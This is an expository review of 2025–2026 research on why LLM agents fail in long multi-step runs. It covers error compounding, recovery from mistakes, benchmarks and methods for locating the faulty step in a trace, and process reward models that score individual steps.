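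Rahman and colleagues also asked LLM judges to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. The share of mistakes that were fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. If an agent wrongly assumes a program is installed, it will go on to issue several commands that fail, so a count of its errors will consist mostly of failed commands.

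### Gradual drift or one early mistake

Failures in long runs are commonly explained in two ways: either the agent makes a serious mistake early on and never recovers, or it drifts off course little by little. Lee argues for drift, using runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once, so neither its ability nor the difficulty of the task can explain the difference.

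For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. The table shows how much higher adherence was in successful runs than in failed ones. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

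| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that the runs are indistinguishable until halfway and that no single early choice decides them, but the data support a weaker claim. The gap is nearly the same at 50% and 75%, although only the gap at 75% is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The p-value at halfway implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.026, so the true gap at that point could be zero or two-thirds of its final size. The clearest result is that the gap more than doubles in the last quarter.

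A late gap also doesn't rule out an early mistake. Adherence records only the names of the tools, and the emissions searcher would have used the same tools to open the 2025 report as it used to open the 2024 one, so its run failed without departing from the usual path. In other tasks, an early mistake might affect the choice of tools only at the end, for example if it leaves the agent without a finished file to submit. The late departure would then result from the failure rather than cause it.

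Another problem with the checkpoints is that "halfway" depends on the run's total length. If agents keep trying for longer after going wrong, the halfway point comes at a later step in failed runs than in successful ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well failure can be predicted after a given number of steps from the start of a run. The researchers trained programs to predict failure from features such as message lengths, error messages and repetition, then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. They measured the chance that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one collection of coding runs, the result was 0.52 after two steps, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. In another, it stayed at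 about 0.50 throughout.

So the early part of a run is usually of little use for predicting how it will end, at least with these methods. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note that a non-significant result means limited detectable signal, not that there was no effect. The rise to 0.65 is also hard to interpret, because fewer than half of the runs in that collection lasted twenty steps.

Studies that look for the mistake itself find it early in the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had annotators mark the error that determined the outcome in 1,184 failed coding runs. The median run was 27 steps long, and the median error came at step 7. Half of the runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, meaning that the annotators saw no successful recovery afterwards. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a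 project's folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place and discovered the problem only at step 23.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that over 85% of errors in a small model's written reasoning on competition mathematics began in the first 30% of the text. When the researchers restarted the reasoning from just before the error, more than 20% of the failed attempts could still reach the right answer.

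These results don't show that early steps are especially dangerous. Wrong solutions in Zhu and colleagues' data were much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the error, which makes the error seem earlier relative to the whole solution. The first mistake also tends to come early even if every step is equally risky. With a constant 9% chance of a fatal error at each step, the median error among runs that fail within 27 steps would be at step 7, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found.

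Zhao and colleagues required annotators to choose one determining error for every failed run, so the labels can't show how many runs had no such error. Rahman and colleagues let annotators answer that there was none, and in 43% of failed runs there was no wrong step to mark. They describe these failures as building up gradually.

Some of these failures are probably cumulative, meaning that many steps each lower the chance of success a little. Suppose a run begins with a success chance of 0.80 and each of 20 steps lowers it by 0.04. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, the first 19 steps would not count as wrong, since success is still possible after each of them. The last step removes the remaining chance, but it wouldn't count as wrong either if it was reasonable on the evidence at the time. An agent that ran out of time, or never had access to the information it needed, could leave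 the same record of acceptable steps. Telling these cases apart would require restarting the run about 2,400 times from just before a single step near the middle, and about 2,400 times from just after it.

The most direct evidence for cumulative failure comes from Shen and colleagues' restarts, which measured the chance of success itself. The sample is small, but in 30 of 47 failed runs, no single drop in that chance made up half of the loss.

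The two accounts often describe the same runs, and both can be right because they measure different things. In the emissions run, someone looking for the first mistake would find it at step 1 and call the failure early, while someone comparing the final answers of successful and failed runs would see a difference only at the end.

### Catching and undoing mistakes

An agent will almost certainly make a mistake in a long enough run. At the software error rate of 3.0% per step, it has a 0.2% chance of completing 200 steps without one. Whether a long task succeeds therefore depends heavily on what happens after a mistake.

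A small change to the simple formula shows how much this matters. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the share of mistakes that someone catches and repairs before they do lasting harm. The chance of success over N steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^N

| Mistakes per step | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 5% |
| 1.5% | None | 22% |
| 3% | 50% | 22% |
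| 3% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.3% | None | 74% |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten helps as much as having the agent make a tenth as many. It may also be easier, because one good check, such as having the emissions checker look at the year, can catch mistakes with many different origins. But repair has to become more reliable as tasks get longer. Over 1,000 steps, repairing 90% of mistakes gives a success rate of only 5%, and bringing the success rate back to 74% requires repairing 99% of them.

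An agent can return to correct steps while its earlier errors remain uncorrected. The emissions writer did nothing wrong, yet the answer it passed on was false. Rahman and colleagues found that about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. The two-state model describes when an agent stops making new mistakes, but not whether anyone repairs the old ones.

Successful agents make mistakes and recover from them. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%), but agents acted on at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted only responses made before a run became unrecoverable. In 39% of the failed runs, the run became unrecoverable at the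 same step as the error, so the agent had no time to respond.

How well agents recover from an error seems to depend heavily on the setting. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents that made a first mistake went on to complete 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The researchers credit the feedback in software work, where tests expose errors and confirm repairs. This is plausible, but they didn't measure recovery without the tests, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

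Noticing a mistake is apparently not enough for an agent to recover from it. In software tasks, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not their written reasoning acknowledged the mistake. In computer-use tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs when it did and 16% when it did not. An agent can notice a mistake and still misjudge its cause. In Zhao and colleagues' data, repairing the wrong problem accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after a run had become unrecoverable.

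Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 68 of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the trace contained evidence against the error before the final failure, much as the date on the emissions report contradicts the team's answer. The agents acted on the evidence in 7 of those runs. In 19 they mentioned it and carried on, and in 41 it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. When agents changed course, they typically made a new plan that kept the false belief. None of the responses fully removed the error, but this is almost inevitable in a sample of failures, because a full recovery would often have made the run succeed. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its labels.

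In the same study, 34 of the 95 runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure, so fixing one fault may not be enough to make a run succeed. In 8 of those 34 runs, the second fault came from the software around the agents, such as a content filter that cut the run short.

An outside monitor could step in when the agents don't, but it can also interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that abandoning a run early and using the saved computing effort on other tasks is worthwhile only if the monitor ranks a failed run above a successful one on the same task about 84% to 93% of the time. The early monitors they tested did so 50% to 55% of the time. Deciding in advance which tasks should get more attempts worked better than abandoning runs in progress. Checking something specific, such as the year of a report, is much easier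 for a monitor than predicting failure from an agent's general behaviour.

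## How well people and models locate failures in a trace

Re-running a chain is expensive and sometimes impossible, so developers usually look for the failing step by reading the trace, or ask an LLM judge to read it. Researchers test the judges by comparing their answers with labels from human experts. In the first such test, in 2025, the judges named the exact step hardly more often than random guessing would. They have improved since, but they still miss the labelled step more than half the time, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to problems with the labels.

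### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When collection of labelled failures, compared three ways for a judge to read a trace:

- All at once: the judge gets the user's question and the whole trace, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the trace grow by one step at a time and decides whether the newest step is a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search.
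- Halving: the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then gets only that half, and continues until one step is left.

A judge that reads step by step assesses each step without seeing what happens later. In the emissions run, it would stop at the planner if it counted the missing year as a mistake, and otherwise probably at the searcher, so it would rarely reach the checker. A judge that reads everything at once sees how the run ended but has to pick one step from a long text. A judge that repeatedly halves the trace makes only about seven decisions for a run of 100 steps, but it can't take back a wrong one. If each decision is right 80% of the time, all seven are right only 21% of the time.

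On one set of traces, reading step by step used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as reading each trace all at once.

### The 2025 results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. One system, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, one team per question. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They sometimes had to visit the web pages that an agent had opened to check whether the missing information was there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these cases until they agreed.

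Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' step accuracy, the share of runs in which the judge names the labelled step, and their agent accuracy, which requires only the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may take many steps and the judge can pick the wrong one. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the user's question.

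| Reading method | Agent, CaptainAgent teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, CaptainAgent teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The study's best-known figures, averaged over the two kinds of system, are 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step. No single judge achieved both, because the agent figure comes from reading the trace all at once and the step figure from reading it step by step. Random guessing would name the right step 11.6% of the time.

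Judges did worse on longer runs. On Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero. The judges were more useful for finding which agent was most often responsible for failures. All three methods identified that agent correctly across the Magentic-One failures, even though many of their individual answers were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the low step accuracy of all-at-once reading to the difficulty of finding a detail in a long text. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o also miscounted steps. It named a step number higher than the last step in the trace in 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the CaptainAgent runs. When they numbered the steps in the trace, its accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on Magentic-One and from 15% to 40% on CaptainAgent. Adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised accuracy to 24% on Magentic-One but lowered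 it to 35% on CaptainAgent. With both changes, GPT-5 reached 24% and 46%. The tests with and without step numbers all supplied the correct answer to the user's question, so that doesn't explain the gain from numbering. The 2025 results therefore understate what even the models of that time could do.

### What a fuller trace adds

TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a coding agent called SWE-Agent. Unlike the traces in Who&When, its traces show what the agents had read. The traces also include metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the design of the system.

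Their best judge of stored traces was an agent that could open individual steps as needed. Using GPT-4o and given the correct answer or the test results, it found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the responsible step in 30.3%. Hiding part of the record made it much worse at finding the step.

| What the judge could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
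| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

If the trace of the emissions run leaves out the checker's instructions, a judge can't tell whether the checker ignored an order to look at the year or never received one. This matters especially for Chen and colleagues' labels, which mark the point of no return and take each agent's role into account.

Knowing the correct answer also helps. Without it, step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A developer testing an agent on prepared questions usually has the answers, but a company investigating a customer's complaint may not.

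Chen and colleagues also used restarted runs to test the judge's proposals. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and wrote what each agent should have produced. The software restarted the run at each suspect step with a changed input, and the judge checked whether the agents improved over the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The gain is only about seven runs, although accuracy rose for all three systems. The judge didn't check the final result, so the method couldn't establish whether the change would have saved the run.

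Early failures in Magentic-One were the hardest to find. The judge located 8% of the failures that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often causes no visible trouble until later steps fail. The judge's accuracy varied much less over the course of a run in the other two systems, so the pattern may depend on how Magentic-One plans and replans.

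### The best results of late 2026

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, because some papers give the judge the correct answer and some test on only part of a collection. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several methods on the same runs, without giving any of them the answer. The table shows step accuracy for some of these methods. ErrorProbe has a judge propose a diagnosis and then verify it. SOAP, the paper's own method, uses the internal activity of a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as it reads the trace.

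| Method | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 14.8% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 23.2% |

SOAP's results are impressive for such a small model, but the tests used only half of each collection. On the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, SOAP's 34.5% is 10 of 29 runs, and its lead over ErrorProbe is less than four runs.

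*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports the best step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compares, beating the previous best by 3.45 points on Magentic-One and 4.40 points on the CaptainAgent teams. The Magentic-One gain equals two runs out of 58. The method starts from the final wrong answer and traces back to the steps that supplied the information behind it. A language model then marks where an error first appeared, which steps passed it on and whether any step corrected it. The method separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a judge reasons about which repair would have prevented the failure.

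On the emissions run, that method would trace the writer's answer back through the checker and the reader to the searcher's choice of report. It would treat later steps as passing on an existing error unless they added a new one or made an important decision. It also has rules for common disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules are sensible, but part of the gain could come from matching the annotators' habits rather than understanding the failures better.

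Training a judge for the task also helps. Xia and colleagues had three other judges review each of a small model's answers, then trained the model on the reviews. Without being given the correct answer, the trained model found the faulty step in 38.1% of their test runs from the CaptainAgent teams. Before training, it found the step in 19.0% of them when reading the trace the same way. The percentages imply a test set of only 42 runs, so the model improved from 8 runs to 16.

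Published scores also aren't always reproducible. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild four methods that had no usable public code, including *AgenTracer*, and couldn't match the original results for any of them.

Larger collections would make such comparisons more reliable. *ReCast* (2026) describes one called Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed, so they know exactly where the error is. But the inserted error may have caused the failure only in combination with an existing flaw, and *DeFA* notes that some of the runs have several acceptable answers. The collection also can't show how well judges handle failures that build up gradually, since a single inserted error set off each failure. Its files can also contain metadata that reveals where the error is, so the tests in *BLADE* (2026) exclude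 that metadata.

### Whether the labels are at fault

A judge can lose marks for a reasonable answer if the label is wrong or if several steps are equally good answers. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible point of failure.
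- In five, it was unclear which agent was responsible. In one of these, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated.
- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

The models matched the labels more often when the labels were certain. GPT-4o's step accuracy was 44% on certain labels and 24% on uncertain ones, and GPT-5's was 53% and 7%.

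With so few runs, only GPT-5's gap is large enough to be convincing, and poor labels are just one possible explanation. In five of the 15 runs whose labels were certain, the labelled step is a request that a content filter blocked, which is probably easy to spot. Runs with several attempts also tend to be long, and judges do worse on long runs anyway. Ma and colleagues had also compared the labels with the models' answers while looking for the cause of the low scores, so they may have been readier to doubt a label that the models had missed. Even when the label seemed sound, GPT-5 failed to match it almost half the time.

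*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by In, Kim and colleagues (2026) goes further and argues that many failures have no single correct label. For a benchmark called MP-Bench, three experts each read the same 289 runs and marked the faulty steps, which took 346 hours altogether. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only one expert marked 56.1%, two marked 27.8% and all three marked 16.2%. The paper attributes these differences to the experts' views of how the task should have gone. For example, one analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

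However, the experts had a different task from the one given to Who&When's annotators. The guide for MP-Bench asked them to mark every action as correct or incorrect, including each repetition of the same error, but they didn't have to decide which action caused the failure. On the emissions run, one expert might mark only the searcher, while a stricter one marks the planner, searcher, reader and checker. They would disagree about three of the four marked steps, even if both thought the searcher had done the most damage.

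A constant difference in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, though. If it did, the strictest expert would have marked every step the other two marked, and the second expert would have marked every step the most lenient one did. To produce the published split, the strictest and most lenient experts would then have had to disagree about 84% of the marked steps, but the highest rate the paper reports for any two experts is about 60%.

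Overlooked errors fit the figures better. Suppose the runs contain 12 obvious errors that every expert marks, and 126 subtle ones that each expert has a one-in-three chance of marking, independently of the others. About 56% of the marked steps would then have one mark, 28% two and 17% three. This almost exactly matches the published split, without any disagreement about what caused the failures. The real experts probably disagreed in some cases, but the split doesn't show how often.

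The second conclusion that In and colleagues draw is that models are good at failure attribution and that earlier benchmarks hid this. They asked each model three times for all the mistakes in a run, then ranked the steps by how often the model had named them. They compared this with a ranking by the number of experts who had marked each step, using a score called nDCG:

nDCG = Σ [ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] ÷ (the same sum for the best possible order)

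Here i is a position in the model's ranking, and gᵢ is the credit for the step at that position, which is higher if more experts marked it. Dividing by the logarithm gives less credit to steps further down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1. In the main version, which counts the first five positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent teams, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

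A score of 0.79 rates the model's ranking of the steps, so it does not mean that the model was right 79% of the time. Suppose all three experts mark the searcher in the emissions run, two mark the checker and one marks the planner. A judge that ranks the checker first, the searcher second and the planner third scores 0.92 if each step's credit is the share of experts who marked it. If the label were the searcher alone, the same judge would get no credit for step accuracy, because its first choice was wrong.

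The comparison with chance isn't strong evidence against single labels either. Using single labels, Ma and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o did about twice as well as random guessing on the CaptainAgent teams when the steps were numbered. MP-Bench's prompt also numbers the steps, and most of the models it tests are newer than GPT-4o. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have to score the same answers against both kinds of label.

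MP-Bench found that asking three different models once each produced better rankings than asking the best single model three times, with a score of up to 0.50 instead of 0.44 on Magentic-One. The different models made more varied suggestions than one model did when asked repeatedly.

People agree more when they share a precise rule. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's three annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on which agent failed and 0.64 on which step failed. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chen and colleagues call 0.64 "moderate-to-substantial", although a common rule of thumb requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. They divided the traces among the annotators and didn't report how many traces more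 than one annotator labeled, so the figure may rest on a small sample.

If this alpha counts only exact matches, two annotators chose the same step in roughly two-thirds of the traces. The best judge in the same study matched the final label in one-third. Uncertain labels therefore probably don't explain all of the judges' errors, though the comparison somewhat favors the annotators because they helped set the final labels. Their agreement also doesn't prove that the chosen steps caused the failures, since people can apply the same rule consistently and still misjudge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

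### Looking for unusual steps

Labels are expensive as well as uncertain, so Yeh and colleagues developed a method called OAT that learns only from successful runs and needs no step labels for training. It works like this:

1. A language model reads the run. OAT averages the model's internal activity over the words in each step and compresses the result into 64 numbers, written h_t for step t.
2. A small network learns from about 80 successful runs how these numbers normally develop over the course of a run.
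3. For a failed run, the network produces the numbers it would expect at each step, ĥ_t. The step's score is the squared distance between the two, e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖².
4. OAT flags a step if its score is higher than 80% of the scores in a separate set of successful runs.

The score measures how far a step departs from the pattern of successful runs, not whether the step caused the failure. A harmless detour can score highly because it is unusual. In the emissions run, opening the 2024 report would look much like opening the 2025 report in a successful run, so the searcher's step could easily get a low score.

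Yeh and colleagues first tested OAT on tool-use tasks similar to those in its training data. On average, 44% of the steps it flagged were ones annotators had labelled as contributing to the failure, and it flagged 48% of all the labelled steps. GPT-5, given each whole trace at once, scored 22% and 18% on the same measures.

On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the labelled step in 45% of runs, compared with 28% for the steps that GPT-5 named. This result is less convincing than it appears, because a single random guess was right in 14% of runs, so three different random guesses would include the labelled step in about 41%. The ranking does contain some information, since the labelled step scored higher than another step from the same run about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. OAT takes about one second per run, including the time the language model takes to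 read the run, compared with 38 seconds for GPT-5. That could make it useful for choosing which steps a person or a slower judge should read first.

A mistake can also make later steps look stranger than the mistake itself. A plausible but wrong tool call, for example, may lead to a series of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately may then pick the last retry. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed SOAP to correct for this. SOAP learns from failed runs, in which most individual steps are still ordinary, and gives a high score to steps that fit the common patterns poorly. It then passes part of each score back to earlier steps:

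S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Sᵢ is the original score of step i, and Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. A later step gets more weight if the language model pays more attention to step i while reading that later step. Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much Bᵢ affects the corrected score. If the checker's message in the emissions run looked abnormal, and the model drew heavily on the searcher's message while reading it, the searcher's score would rise.

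The correction addresses a real problem, but attention is only a rough guide to causes. It shows what text a model used while reading the trace, and that model may not be the one that ran the agents. SOAP learns the common patterns without step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels from a separate 20% of the runs to choose its settings, including which patterns to use and the value of γ.

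## How to judge whether each step was well reasoned

Finding the step responsible for a failure is only one reason to look inside a run. Developers also score every step, including in runs that succeeded, so that they can train agents, choose the best of several attempts or stop a run before it does damage. Such scores are hard to compare, because calling a step "good" can mean at least four things:

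- The step is factually correct.
- It follows from what the agent knew at the time.
- It raises the success chance, or at least doesn't lower it.
- It obeys the rules of the task.

These differ in the emissions run. Suppose the agents after the planner work only from its instructions and one another's messages. The planner tells the reader to put a year next to every figure, but it tells the checker only to compare figures with the page.

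| Step | States nothing false | Follows from what the agent knew | Obeys its instructions | Change in success chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner omits the year | Yes | No | Yes | −0.10 |
| 2. Searcher opens the 2024 report | Yes | Yes | Yes | −0.35 |
| 3. Reader extracts 48,000 | Yes | Yes | No | −0.10 |
| 4. Checker approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | −0.25 |
| 5. Writer reports "under the limit" | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

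The checker fails only the standard based on the chance of success. Its approval followed from what it saw but ended the run's last chance of succeeding. A different agent fails each of the other three standards. The writer stated something false, the planner dropped a year that the user had given, and the reader broke an instruction. The searcher passes all three of those standards, even though it did the most damage.

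"Well reasoned" is closest to the second meaning, which is easy to judge unfairly because a grader usually knows more than the agent did. A grader who knows that the true figure is 53,000 can easily feel that the checker should have been suspicious. Hiding the right answer and the later steps from the grader reduces this problem. Rule-following needs a separate score because an agent can break a rule and still get the right result, as in the customer-service runs with hidden violations.

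### Scoring with a rubric

The simplest way to score steps is to give an LLM judge a rubric, or written scoring guide. Fan and colleagues, for example, wrote one for their +1, 0 and −1 labels. An agent can earn +1 by noticing and fixing an earlier mistake, and it gets 0 when a valid web address returns an error. Reasons for −1 include misreading a tool's result, inventing evidence, breaking a policy and repeating a failed action without changing anything.

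The −1 label therefore covers factual errors, poor inferences, broken rules and lost progress. Steps that depend on a −1 step inherit the label, so the checker would get −1 like the planner, despite making no mistake of its own. One number per step is convenient, but a developer who wants to know what to fix has to ask the judge about each kind of fault separately.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score intermediate steps and not only final results. The idea developed in mathematics, where a solution is a short series of written steps and an expert can check each one. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training on answers with training on steps. PRM800K, a dataset released a year later, contains 75,000 mathematical solutions in which people labelled about 800,000 steps.

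Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to label steps automatically. *Math-Shepherd*, a method from 2024, samples continuations from each step and labels the step by whether they reach the right answer. The resulting score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, whereas a human labeler judges whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step that the model usually corrects later can therefore score well even if a human labeler would mark it wrong.

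Continuations are much harder to collect for agents, because many of their actions can't be undone. Oh and colleagues also note that trained reward models often work poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data. Earlier process reward models for agents, such as the one Xi and colleagues trained, mostly relied on continuations in fairly simple environments.

Tests of step scoring on tool-using agents followed in 2026. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge individual decisions across many kinds of tools, so that they can guide an agent's search and drop bad attempts early. Fan and colleagues ran the most informative test, in which 20 general-purpose language models acted as process reward models by labelling the same steps that the experts labelled.

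| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

None of these is a leading model any more, so the best current judges may well do better. A judge that called every step correct would score about 63% in the first column, going by how common each label is in the data. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than that, and Qwen3-30B only slightly higher.

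Gemini 3 Flash, however, was close to human performance. The original annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen labels suggested by three language models. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without those suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, less than three points above Gemini.

The second column also credits a judge for flagging nothing in a run with no wrong step, so 65.8% is not the rate at which Gemini found the first error in faulty runs. Judges leaned towards +1 and found the 0 label hardest. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty with 0 to exploration, since it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful.

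Step scores can still help to choose between several attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues had a judge pick one of eight runs for each of a set of GAIA research questions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 (with thinking) judged only whether each run had succeeded, it picked a correct run for 56.6% of the questions. When it also used its step scores to choose among the runs it considered successful, that share rose to 64.2%. With Gemini as the judge, the share rose from 56.6% to 58.5%. The percentages imply only 53 questions, so the step scores gained DeepSeek four questions and Gemini one.

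### Scores from an agent's own training

Oh and colleagues avoid both human labels and restarts. Their score, which they call the "progress advantage", is the logarithmic ratio described earlier. The ratio applies to each token, so scoring a step means combining the values for its tokens, for example by averaging:

score = (1/n) Σ log [ π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the step, π* is the model after reinforcement learning and π_ref is the model before it. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the token contributes log 3, or 1.10. If training lowered it from 0.2 to 0.05, the token contributes −1.39.

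The comparison with the earlier model matters because unusual text isn't necessarily bad. In one customer-service run, the trained model gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, probably because they look so different from ordinary language. The earlier model also gave them low probabilities, so the ratio came out positive.

Oh and colleagues tested the score by using it to choose one of eight runs per task. The table shows the success rate of the chosen runs, averaged over four benchmarks.

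| How the run was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A successful run whenever there was one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Choosing runs by progress advantage achieved about half the possible gain over choosing at random, while the trained reward models achieved almost none. But the benefit came from two of the benchmarks. On the other two, choosing among eight runs did no better than running the agent once with the randomness switched off. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the results somewhat, although they report that a single fixed method still beat the alternatives.

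They also checked whether the score could separate successful runs from failed ones. On airline service tasks, it did this better than a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge for three of the four agents, but on retail tasks the judge was far better for three of the four. So the score is cheap to run but doesn't replace a capable judge.

The score is hard to use in practice because companies seldom release the exact model from which reinforcement learning started. To test how well a substitute works, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using the score with the true starting model, they picked a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles. With a related base model instead, they beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. A company that scores its own agents would not have this problem.

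The progress advantage is meant to approximate the change in the chance of success, but it depends on what training rewarded. If training usually rewarded approving figures that matched, the emissions checker could get a high score for the approval that ended the run.

### Marking faulty stretches of a research run

A single step is sometimes too small a unit to judge. An agent that rewords a search query five times has taken five steps toward one aim, and labeling each query separately reveals little. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides runs into "spans", continuous stretches of work with one local aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates.

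The study covered deep-research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching for and combining evidence from many sources. Three models each attempted 465 questions in two agent systems, producing 2,790 runs. For each run, two language models proposed faulty spans, and two of seven human experts checked the proposals, added missing spans and settled disagreements. Each expert spent more than 300 hours on this.

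A span counted as an error if it introduced, relied on, strengthened or finalised an unsupported or mistaken judgement that affected how the agent reached its answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected did not count. Under this rule, treating the figure in the 2024 emissions report as the answer would be an error, but just opening the report would not.

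Wang and colleagues found errors in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. They sorted the errors into 18 types in six families:

- constraint handling, such as misreading or forgetting a condition in the question
- search and retrieval, such as looking among the wrong candidates
- evidence, such as stating a conclusion that no source supports
- entities, such as confusing two people or attaching a fact to the wrong one
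- information processing, such as miscalculating or misreading a table
- process control, such as sticking to an early guess.

Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with them failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, including missed checks and sticking to an early guess. An unsupported claim can still be true, whereas an agent that settles on the wrong candidate will usually give the wrong answer.

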